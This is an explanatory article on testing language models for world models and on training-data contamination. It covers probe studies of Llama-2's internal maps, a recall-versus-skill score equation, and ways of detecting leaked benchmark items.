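# Testing Language Models for World Models: Training-Data Contamination in Realistic and Synthetic Tasks

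## World models, contamination, and realistic and synthetic tasks

In artificial intelligence research, a world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have world models. Asking a chatbot questions about the world doesn't settle this, because its training text is so large that a right answer may repeat something in it. Many researchers therefore test models in small invented worlds. This removes the concern about repeated answers, but success on a toy grid or a made-up game may not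 carry over to anything else.

### Why prediction might produce a world model

A language model learns by guessing text. Its developers collect a corpus, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each token given the ones before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

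L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the guess depends on, and Θ stands for the parameters. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for correct answers in areas like mathematics and code. Nothing in the formula mentions a world, so whether a world model comes out of it is an empirical question.

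There is a decent argument that a language model should learn a world model, because some tokens are hard to guess without following the situation in the text. Andreas, in *Language Models as World Models*, borrows an old example in which two friends are shopping for a present for Jack. One suggests a top. The other objects that Jack already has one, and adds, "He will". A sensible continuation is that Jack will return the new top, and keeping track of who owns what helps a model predict this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues more generally that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that predicts it accurately ends up with a compressed representation of the world behind the text.

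The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Sutskever in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, alongside researchers who think nearly the opposite. Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun attribute the models' success largely to "approximate retrieval" from a vast memorised store. Quanta Magazine favours another account, "bags of heuristics", or many unconnected rules of thumb that each work in some situations and sometimes contradict each other. All three accounts predict good performance on familiar questions, but their predictions differ for unfamiliar ones.

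*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a theorem about agents rather than text predictors. Any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model one can extract from them is less accurate. The result depends mainly on the goals being diverse, a condition that a system has not met just by predicting the next move in one game very well. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly argues that although text contains countless descriptions of actions and their consequences, training a language model on it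 does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of time.

### A frog on a row of lily pads

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a small world in which a frog sits on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right" or "left" when it jumps and "stay" when it sits, and a listener hears only the calls. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1.

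The *state* is the pad the frog is on. The *transition* is the rule for how a call changes the state. "Right" adds one to the pad number, "left" subtracts one, and "stay" changes nothing. The frog cannot go left from pad 1 or right from pad 5. A *prediction* is a guess about the next call.

A model can make good predictions without tracking the state. The histories "right, right, stay, left" and "right" both put the frog on pad 2, so they lead to the same state and allow the same calls from then on. Pads 2, 3 and 4 are different states, but they permit the same next calls. A program that always answers "stay" never makes an illegal prediction, because staying is legal everywhere, yet it contains no information about pads. Telling the middle pads apart requires looking more than one call ahead: the frog can call "right" three times in a row from pad 2, but only once from pad 4.

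Definitions of "world model" differ mostly in how much of this they ask for.

- Zhu asks for little: a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.
- Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask only for the state and leave the effects of actions to future work, but they insist that the state be inside the network, in a form that a simple function can read off.
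- Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe a world model as a set of states plus a mapping from each input to a state. A model has learned it if, after a little training on some new question about the frog, it treats histories that end on the same pad alike and histories that end on different pads differently.

Jacob Andreas's scale, which Mitchell summarises, ranks candidate world models by the questions they can answer. From lowest to highest, the levels are a look-up table of stored answers, a map, an orrery (a clockwork model of the solar system that shows how things move) and a full simulator. For the pond, a map gives the row of pads, an orrery gives the frog's position after the next call, and only a simulator could show what would happen if someone took pad 4 away.

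For testing, a definition towards the upper end of that scale is useful. A world model is a model's representation of the states a domain can be in and of how actions or events change them. The model must be able to use this representation for questions beyond those it was trained on, which excludes a look-up table.

### Behaviour and internal representation

A language model could give the right answers about the pond without having an internal representation of the frog's position. It could also have that representation and still give wrong answers. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of every move sequence, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

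Their own definition is about internals, and it is less forbidding than it looks. Let α turn the world into the input the network receives (the calls), let f₁ be the part of the network that turns the input into internal activations, and let g be a simple function, usually a linear one, that reads a quantity off those activations. Researchers call such a g a probe once they have trained it for the job. Let φ be the direct description of the world, here "the frog is on pad 3". The network contains a world model if

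φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

which means that reading the pad number off the activations gives the same result as looking at the frog.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the state directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could compute the state from the output; if the task is to name the pad, we should expect to find the pad number inside the network. It is *causal* if it affects the network's output. The frog example fails the first condition. The pad number is always one plus the number of "rights" minus the number of "lefts", which is a linear function of the calls, so a linear probe that finds the pad number in the activations has found something that was already in the data. If the frog could call "right" on the last pad and stay put, this sum would no longer work,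 so even a small change to an invented world can change what a probe's result means.

Vafa and colleagues prefer behavioural evidence, arguing that the internals of large models are hard to interpret and may not reflect how a model acts on new data. Van Duijn and colleagues would collect evidence at three levels: what the model does, what information its activations encode, and whether changing that information changes what the model does. The best-known case with evidence at all three levels is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. But examining a model's internals requires access to its weights, which the companies behind most commercial models do not give. Outsiders can therefore study only these models' behaviour, where a memorised answer looks identical to one the model worked out.

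### Two kinds of contamination

Contamination occurs when the training data contains material that lets a model do well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The plainest kind is item-level contamination, in which the training data includes the test questions or their answers. This is common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of one large web corpus that flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

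Training data can contaminate a test without matching its wording. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that counts synonym swaps and translations as contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use "soft contamination" to mean training on items that match a test item in content but have quite different text, so standard filters miss them.

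World-level contamination is harder to identify. It occurs when the questions are new but the training data described the facts or rules of the world they ask about. The closest published category is probably the "semantic level" in *DCR* (2025), whose example pairs a test sentence naming Donald Trump as the 47th US president with a training sentence about Kamala Harris losing the 2024 election. The two sentences share no distinctive words, but the training sentence reveals much of what the test sentence states. Similarly, the question of how to get from one particular Manhattan street corner to another may never have appeared on a web page, but a great many pages describe the street grid.

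Whether prior knowledge of Manhattan counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to find out whether a model has a usable map of Manhattan, it doesn't matter that the model learned the map from text. But prior knowledge spoils a test of whether the model can build a map of an unfamiliar place from what it is told. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates facts tied to named things, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, from general knowledge, such as arithmetic or what an election is. A test of reasoning in a new world has to remove the first kind, but it can hardly remove the second, because the model needs general knowledge to reason at all.

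Domain-level contamination, a category described in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), fits neither kind neatly. It occurs when the training data contain other items from the same source as the test, as when someone splits a benchmark in two at random, trains on one half and tests on the other. No test item has leaked, but the model can learn patterns specific to that benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains from soft contamination that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. People who build synthetic tests should worry about this more than they sometimes do, because a held-out set from the same generating program is, by construction, a random split.

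### Realistic, counterfactual and synthetic tasks

A realistic task is about the actual world or an established human activity, such as finding a route through Manhattan, playing chess, or naming the person Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after. A synthetic task, such as the lily pad task, takes place in a world made for the study, whose rules and states the researcher knows completely. Some tasks mix the two to varying degrees.

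Counterfactual tasks change one of the usual conditions of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. The general procedure stays the same while the answers change, so a model with a transferable method should do about equally well on both versions, provided they are equally hard. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the altered worlds are absent from training data. Base 9 is well known, and the swapped arrangement is a starting position in Chess 960, a variant that people play.

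The parallel worlds of Gu and colleagues are more synthetic. They keep the relations among real people and places but replace the names, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Caleb Ardent doesn't exist, but the world around him has the complex structure of the real one. The lily-pad task doesn't have that structure.

A task's position on this scale does not determine whether it is contaminated. Movement along a line with two ends is a standard exercise in probability courses, so a chatbot given a description of the frog is dealing with a familiar kind of world. An exam that a physicist wrote last week and never posted is realistic, yet it may be uncontaminated.

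### Synthetic tests and synthetic training data

People use "synthetic" to describe both tests and training data, and confusing the two leads to errors in arguments about contamination. For a test, the word describes the world the model is tested on, while for training data it describes where the examples came from. Synthetic and realistic tests are each used with models trained on synthetic data and with models trained on non-synthetic data, so all four combinations occur.

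| | Realistic test task | Synthetic test task |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data from people** | A chatbot trained on web text gives directions in Manhattan | The same chatbot answers questions about Caleb Ardent |
| **Synthetic training data** | A small network trained on computer-generated routes gives directions in Manhattan | A small network trained only on the frog's calls predicts the next call |

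The lower left box is the one that people misclassify. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, but a computer generated the routes between them, either as shortest paths or as shortest paths with some noise. Another training set used random walks through the streets. The training data are therefore largely artificial, even though the city is real. The choice of routes matters because a network can only learn about streets that its data cover, and sensible trips leave out many of the odd turns that a random walk includes.

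Synthetic training data does not guarantee a clean test either. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes two ways in which problems adapted from public sources could have reached a small model. The model's original training text may have included the sources, or the larger model that generated the synthetic exercises may have memorised the sources and reproduced some of their content. Only a private, human-written test set avoided both risks. The gains on that set were about the same as on the public material (5.7 points, against 5.6 and 5.9), which suggests that leakage did not cause the improvement.

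### The evaluator's problem

Realistic tasks resemble the uses people care about, so the training data are likely to contain them, or at least to describe the world they are set in. Synthetic tasks let researchers control the states, the rules and sometimes every training token, but they may not be representative of any other task. Many use templates so plain ("David is a farmer", "David likes birdwatching") that they barely resemble the documents a deployed system processes.

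Results on synthetic tasks are also harder to interpret than they seem. Gu and colleagues observe that a model may fail in an unfamiliar world either because the reasoning is too hard or because it lacks the background facts it usually relies on. A success shows that the model can reason without those facts, but not how much it relies on them the rest of the time, which a user would probably want to know.

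Anyone running or judging such a test can most easily start with the realistic task and estimate the score that recall alone could produce. If the training data are open to inspection, the next step is to search them. If recall could still explain the score, the evaluator can alter the task so that remembered answers no longer help and, if that is not enough, build a new world and train a model on it. Each of these approaches needs a measure, preferably chosen before seeing the results, that would catch the program that always answers "stay". Testing an existing model instead requires a new environment whose rules the model has to work out for itself. The last and hardest decision is how much a result from one environment, or from three or four, supports a claim about others.

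## Working out what recall alone could explain on a realistic task

Suppose a test asks whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west. The answer is Reno, at about 119.8° W against 118.2° W, which surprises people because Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast and Reno is inland. A model with a usable map of the western United States would answer correctly, but a model without one might too. Before concluding that the model has such a map, an evaluator should work out how else the training text could have produced the answer.

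### From training text to a right answer

The model may have seen the question in training. It is an old piece of trivia, and many web pages probably include both the question and its answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that language models can memorise stretches of training text word for word, and the model only needs to recall one word to answer this question.

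The training text may also contain the same item in different words. If it says, in English or Spanish, that Los Angeles is east of Reno, any model that can reverse the relation can answer whether Reno is west of Los Angeles.

Failing that, the model may have stored facts about the two cities. Encyclopaedias give both longitudes, and a model that retrieves and compares them will correctly answer the Reno question and the same question about any other pair of cities with entries. This world-level contamination is much harder to dismiss as cheating, since comparing two positions is a fair part of using a map.

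A stock solution is a procedure that works on most problems of a type, which the model applies without checking whether it fits. For American cities, comparing the states usually works, though it gives the wrong answer for Reno. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on one question template about a lake and tested on five others. Someone on the east shore of a lake has the water to the west, whereas someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. The model was nearly perfect on three of the test templates but scored 0%, worse than guessing, on the two about the sea, where it gave the exact opposite of the right answer. An evaluator who tested it only on lakes would have reported excellent spatial reasoning.

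Finally, the wording of a question can reveal the answer. People seldom ask which of two cities is further west unless the answer is surprising, so a model that always picks the less obvious city should beat chance on trivia questions. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a language model that did very well on a test of whether one sentence implies another, largely by checking how many words the two sentences shared. Its performance fell dramatically on sentences where that trick didn't work. The small model in the lake experiments also relied on wording. When its training included both lake and sea templates, it used the word "side" as a shortcut, because "side", unlike "shore", went with only one rule. It scored 61% on the templates it had not seen.

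A model can use all of these routes, even within one test. Beckmann and Queloz argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in language models, so the useful question is which of them produce the answers on a given task. A total score combines their contributions.

### Why one score cannot separate recall from skill

A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model recalls a share c of the test items and answers those correctly with probability m. It answers the rest with skill s, the probability of getting an item right without having seen it. The overall score is

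S = c·m + (1 − c)·s

and solving for skill gives

s = (S − c·m) / (1 − c)

Let the score be S = 0.80, and let recalled items come out right 95% of the time, so m = 0.95.

| Share recalled, c | Part of the score from recall, c·m | Skill on the rest, s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.45 |

All three rows describe a model that scores 80%. There is one equation with two unknowns (three if m is also unknown), so every pair of c and s on the curve fits the result equally well. The number of answer options narrows the range a little. On a two-option test like the Reno question, guessing gives s = 0.5, which corresponds to c = 2/3, so the last row would need a model that does worse than guessing on unseen items. That is unusual, though it happened with the sea.

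An evaluator needs a second measurement. They could estimate c by searching the training data, or measure s directly on items that the model cannot have seen, for instance by comparing scores on real and invented names. The estimate of c has to be more precise when contamination is high. If c is 0.10, give or take 0.05, then s lies between 0.77 and 0.79, a difference that would rarely matter. If c is 0.70, give or take 0.05, s could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.52.

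The equation oversimplifies in two ways. First, s may not match the model's skill on the whole test, because seen items are rarely a random sample. Famous cities turn up more often in training text, and questions about them are probably easier, so the model might have answered many of the recalled items without recall. Second, the equation treats recall as all or nothing. This is reasonable for a memorised question, but a stored table of longitudes helps with every item on the test. If that counts as recall, then c = 1 and s drops out, leaving S = m.

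### The map inside Llama-2

If a score cannot separate stored facts from a map, perhaps the model's internal activations can. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract, in their words, "an actual map of the world". They collected names of places, people, artworks and news headlines with known positions or dates, and ran each name through the Llama-2 models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They saved the activations at the name's last token. Stacking these gives a matrix A, and the true coordinates or dates give a matrix Y. They then fitted a linear probe W by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

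W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To make a prediction for a new name, the probe multiplies the name's activation vector by W. Gurnee and Tegmark scored predictions for names left out of the probe's training data using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

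The results for the largest model were strong, except in New York City, where most of the places are obscure.

| Dataset | Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with the whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
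| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. It was higher in larger models, and nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, improved it little.

The last two columns address one way the result could mislead, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. The model might have one feature per country, which is on for places in that country and off for the rest. A probe could multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every town at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the geography from its training coordinates, while the model would store only which places belong to which country.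 To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country missing and measured the proximity error, which is the fraction of places that the probe puts closer to the target's true position than it puts the target itself. Random placement gives 0.5. The error more than doubled for world places but stayed far below 0.5. The probe put missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map and concede that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same pattern.

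They also found single neurons that track place or date, and intervened on a few. Setting one "time neuron" to different values changed the decade that Llama-2-7b predicted for a song, a film and a book. They concluded only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", not a dynamic, causal one. On Andreas's scale this is a map, as Mitchell says of similar findings, because it is static.

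### The critics and a cheaper baseline

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the numbers but rejected the interpretation. The probe's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Work from 2009 and 2017 had already recovered rough geography from text with much simpler methods. This is possible because, for example, Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. Marcus also described a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The tester picks a city that the map puts in the sea, asks the model how far it is from a correctly placed city, and checks whether the answer follows from the wrong position. Davis was confident that it wouldn't. This is a good test of whether the model uses the map, though the misplacement may be the probe's error rather than the model's.

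Davis also complained that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the ends meet. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a later forum post, in effect addresses this by training probes for points in three-dimensional space, where 180° east and 180° west coincide. But the spherical shape still comes from the coordinates given to the probe.

The most thorough reply came three years later, when *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the analysis of world places and historical figures with static word vectors in place of a language model. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to appear near, so averaging the vectors for the words in a name involves no processing of context. This resembles Li and colleagues' condition that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function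 could get the answer from the input. The averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Vectors tied to particular Wikipedia articles, which are separate for places that share a name, reached 0.79 and 0.80 on the names they covered. On year of death, they were statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B.

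Some of the associations in the vectors are quite odd. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings like "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue".

Barenholtz's finding about R² itself is probably more damaging. A predictor that knows only a place's true country, and always answers with the average position of that country's places, scores 0.96, higher than every model. Replacing Llama-2's own latitude predictions with the average prediction for each country raises its score from 0.88 to 0.93. A high R² on world places therefore shows mainly that the activations identify the country, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though this was still higher than the 0.06 and 0.05 for the plain word vectors.

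Some evidence points the other way. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, so the activations do contain some information about location within a country. Barenholtz did not reanalyse the US places, where knowing the country doesn't help but knowing the state would. The article vectors also had an advantage over a language model, because someone had already worked out which place each name meant, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places.

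Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every representation, including Llama-2's, then did worse than guessing the average. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's result for missing countries, because a probe trained without Poland can still do well by placing Polish towns near German ones, while one trained without the Americas has no neighbours to go by. The failure is better evidence about the probe than about the model, because the probe could fail even if the model's own map were good. A linear fit to part of a curved arrangement need not extend to the rest.

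### Stored coordinates, co-occurrences or geography

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such maps appear at all. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. Their assumption is that for names of places or times

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · Pⱼ · C(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two places or times and C is some function of that distance. They prove that when names are evenly spaced and this holds, simple word-embedding models arrange them in smooth waves from which a linear probe can read the coordinates, provided the slow waves dominate. Nobody has to store a coordinate for this to work.

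Karkada and colleagues' next experiment makes this result less favorable to the critics than it seems. They deleted the statistics on how often the names of months occur together, and the embeddings of the months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of words like "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, so the embeddings can recover the time of year from a large part of the vocabulary. The researchers suggest that the same argument works for geography. If so, the co-occurrences themselves record where places are, and "statistics" and "geography" are not entirely separate answers to what the map contains.

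A decodable map is therefore good evidence that a model has absorbed information about where places are, mostly at the level of countries, but poor evidence that it uses this information for anything beyond association. Testing for such use requires looking at what the model can do.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the activations for city names in a small model, GPT-Neo, and measured how well it then predicted each city's country. Moving a city's internal position closer to its true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, while moving it away cut accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero. They take the drop as proof that the model uses the position information, and suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already near its best. But eighty steps of deliberately harmful editing might break an activation whatever it encodes, although random changes did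 no harm in a related experiment. In a more specific test, moving Tokyo's internal position to that of Buenos Aires made Argentina and Brazil more likely answers and Japan less likely, but not by enough to change the model's final answer.

Newly described scenes are more informative than cities because the training text cannot contain their layout. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering a model's internal representation of an object's position and then asking the model where the object was. The answer followed the edit in 100 out of 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right" and 5 for "behind". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports weaker results. Probes recovered spatial variables with an R² of at most 0.40, different spatial tasks shared few internal features, and the features had little influence on the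 model's decisions.

One can also draw a map from a model's behaviour alone. The forum post *how does a blind model see the earth* asks models whether each point on a grid of coordinates is land or water and colours the map accordingly. The smallest model in one family answers "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, rough continents appear as smooth blobs, whereas a list of memorised locations would appear as spikes around cities. Commenters objected that coordinates are all over Wikipedia. The models clearly fill in between the points they have read about, but the objection still has some force because the area between two points on land is usually land too.

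Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, test recall separately from inference about unseen places. They trained three language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using descriptions from Airbnb listings, and left some regions of each city out of the training data. Before this training, the models did about as badly as picking descriptions at random, so most of their later ability came from the listings. Giving locations as coordinates in text produced the best recall of places in the training data, but a continuous numerical encoding, in which nearby places get similar inputs, worked better in the left-out regions. Testing only on familiar locations would therefore have favoured the system that did worse on new ones. However, the left-out regions are in the same cities as the training data, so a model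 can describe them with some success by treating them as similar to the areas next to them.

### Are learned facts the world model?

An obvious objection to treating stored facts as contamination is that a language model learns almost entirely from text, so any world model it acquires will come from text about the world. An evaluator who discounts everything the model learned from text would therefore discount the world model too.

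This objection is right about the claim that a model *holds* knowledge of a place, as with the map of Manhattan. Beckmann and Queloz call such knowledge "state-of-the-world understanding", in which the model states a fact because of its internal connections between, say, Michael Jordan and basketball. Item-level contamination is still a problem, however, because a model that has memorised "Reno" as the answer to one question may know neither city's longitude, and could easily get a question about Reno and San Diego wrong.

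The objection is much weaker against the claim that a model can apply what it knows to questions nobody has written down. Davis's distance test examines this ability, since a model could store the positions of two places and never combine them. Beckmann and Queloz reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule connecting them. They point to "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise for a long stretch of training, then abruptly starts to generalise, usually while becoming simpler internally. A model could get the same score on a geography test of familiar facts before and after such a change.

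The objection gives no support to the claim that a language model can *build* a world model of something new. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists facts about the world and the way an environment responds to actions as separate components of an agent's world model, and a system can know many facts about the world while knowing nothing about a particular new environment. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), when developers ask a language model, without further training, to predict the results of actions, such as the web page that a click will bring up, the predictions are only as good as the model's existing knowledge of the domain. Prompting alone cannot supply rules the model lacks, and the errors grow as the plan gets longer. Marcus suggests a more direct test, in which the model is shown a map of an invented continent and asked whether a traveller between two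 kingdoms has to cross a third country. The model could use its knowledge of how maps work to answer, but not facts about real places, such as the location of Reno.

The value of c therefore depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model knows the geography of the western United States, only memorised questions count as recall, and retrieving two longitudes and comparing them is part of the skill s. If the claim is that the model can learn the layout of an unfamiliar region, using stored longitudes counts as recall too. Recall could then answer every question about real cities, so c is 1, and a score of 0.80, or even 1.00, gives no estimate of s.

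## Checking whether a realistic task was in the training data

To use the recall-and-skill equation, an evaluator needs an estimate of c, the share of the test that the model recalls. The natural way to get one is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. Pythia and OLMo, two model families built for research, are exceptions. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, reviewed 23 recent model releases and found that only three included contamination results. For most models, an evaluator has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test, and several popular methods for doing this perform barely better than chance.

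| Check | What the evaluator needs | A positive result shows | A negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | The training text | Some of the item's wording was in it | Rewordings and translations |
| Search by meaning | The training text and a way to judge matches | An equivalent item was in it | Equivalents outside the part searched |
| Completion | Permission to prompt the model | The model memorised the item | Items it learned but does not recite |
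| Probability of the text | Token probabilities and comparable unseen text | The item is more familiar than the comparison text | A great deal, if the test is weak |
| Order of the items | Token probabilities | The model saw the file in its published order | Items that arrived singly or reworded |
| Marker string | A string planted before release | A file with the string was in the data | Copies without the string |
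| Items newer than the cutoff | Reliable dates | Recall may have helped on older items | Leaks in later stages of training |
| Fresh items of the same kind | New items and a baseline | Recall raised the score on the old items | Gains that spread to the new items |

### Searching the training text

With the text in hand, the simplest check is to look for shared wording. The evaluator takes every run of n consecutive tokens in the test item, called an n-gram (13 is a common choice of n), and works out

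η = (n-grams of the item that occur in the training text) / (all n-grams of the item)

A 40-token question contains 28 overlapping runs of 13 tokens. If 7 of them occur in the corpus, η, the fraction of runs that match, is 0.25. Whether the question counts as contaminated then depends on the threshold. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a text as unseen only if η is below 0.2, while an earlier benchmark set the threshold at 0.8. A match also doesn't prove that the question itself was in the corpus, since a new question that quotes a famous passage will share that passage with the corpus.

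A search that finds no overlap may be broken, so it helps to test it on material known to be in the training data. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports no overlap between 339 training prompts and three test sets. The same search recovered all 83 problems from a competition that the prompts did include. However, it covered only one late round of training, not the corpus used to train the original model.

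Rewording is a bigger problem. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for reworded test items by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and ranking training texts by their similarity to each test item. High similarity often means only a shared topic, so they had a language model judge whether the closest matches were equivalent. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in this data, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. Filtering had also missed exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has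 since fixed.

The significance of the 100% depends on how matches were found and counted. One of the matched MBPP items asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a textbook exercise that any large collection of code will contain. The test also used a broad definition of an equivalent, which included training texts that posed a more general problem or supplied the key insight. With a hundred candidates per item, even a small false-positive rate could produce false matches, so Spiesberger and colleagues put the flagged pairs through a second, stricter judge. On the other hand, they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so they could have missed other equivalents.

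### Asking the model for the test

An evaluator without access to the training corpus can give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it writes the second half. But the first half of a question often makes much of the rest predictable. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. The evaluator gives the model a few solved examples and one question, then lets it keep writing after it answers. Any other test item that appears with its reference answer can only have come from the model. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The method still produces some false positives. On WinoGrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, all four models tested appeared to leak 13 to 14% of the items,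 probably because a model can write one item in a pair after seeing the other.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes a corrected score that marks every leaked item wrong. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first to last of the four models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its score falls from 91.21 to 17.21. But the corrected score is clearly a lower bound on what the model can do, and a very low one. Since 80.1% of GSM8K had leaked, the remaining 17.21 points all came from the other 19.9% of the questions. The model therefore answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Some of the 19.9% may have leaked too, as the check counts only word-for-word copies.

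A looser version of the check also works on agents. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included vocal ranges for all four parts, which the hidden grading test enforces but the instructions leave out. Vocal ranges in choral music are fairly standard, so this is weaker evidence than a copied typo. Stronger evidence comes from comparing it with the previous model, Kimi-K3. While solving tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden requirements on 9 of 63, and Kimi-K3 did so on 1.

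Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a completion check to *TEXT2WORLD*, their benchmark for world models. In each task, a model reads a plain-English description of a small world and writes its rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. For an action such as "move", the model has to state what must be true beforehand (the robot is in a place connected to the next one) and what changes afterwards. The reference files came from public repositories and planning competitions, so models could well have seen them in training. To check, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of each file, had it write the rest, and counted the 10-grams that matched the real file, allowing up to four mismatches. The mean match rate was 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier benchmarks. They take the low rate to suggest that performance on the benchmark reflects an understanding of the domains.

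The comparison shows that GPT-4 could recite much more of the older benchmarks. But the 0.04 is limited evidence against contamination. It describes only GPT-4, whereas the benchmark tested 16 models and DeepSeek-R1 did best. A model may also have learned from a file that it cannot recite from 20 tokens. Much of the scoring rewards correct preconditions and effects, and a model could remember their structure but write them with different names, so that few 10-grams match. Hu and colleagues say that PDDL is so widely used that contamination is hard to eliminate.

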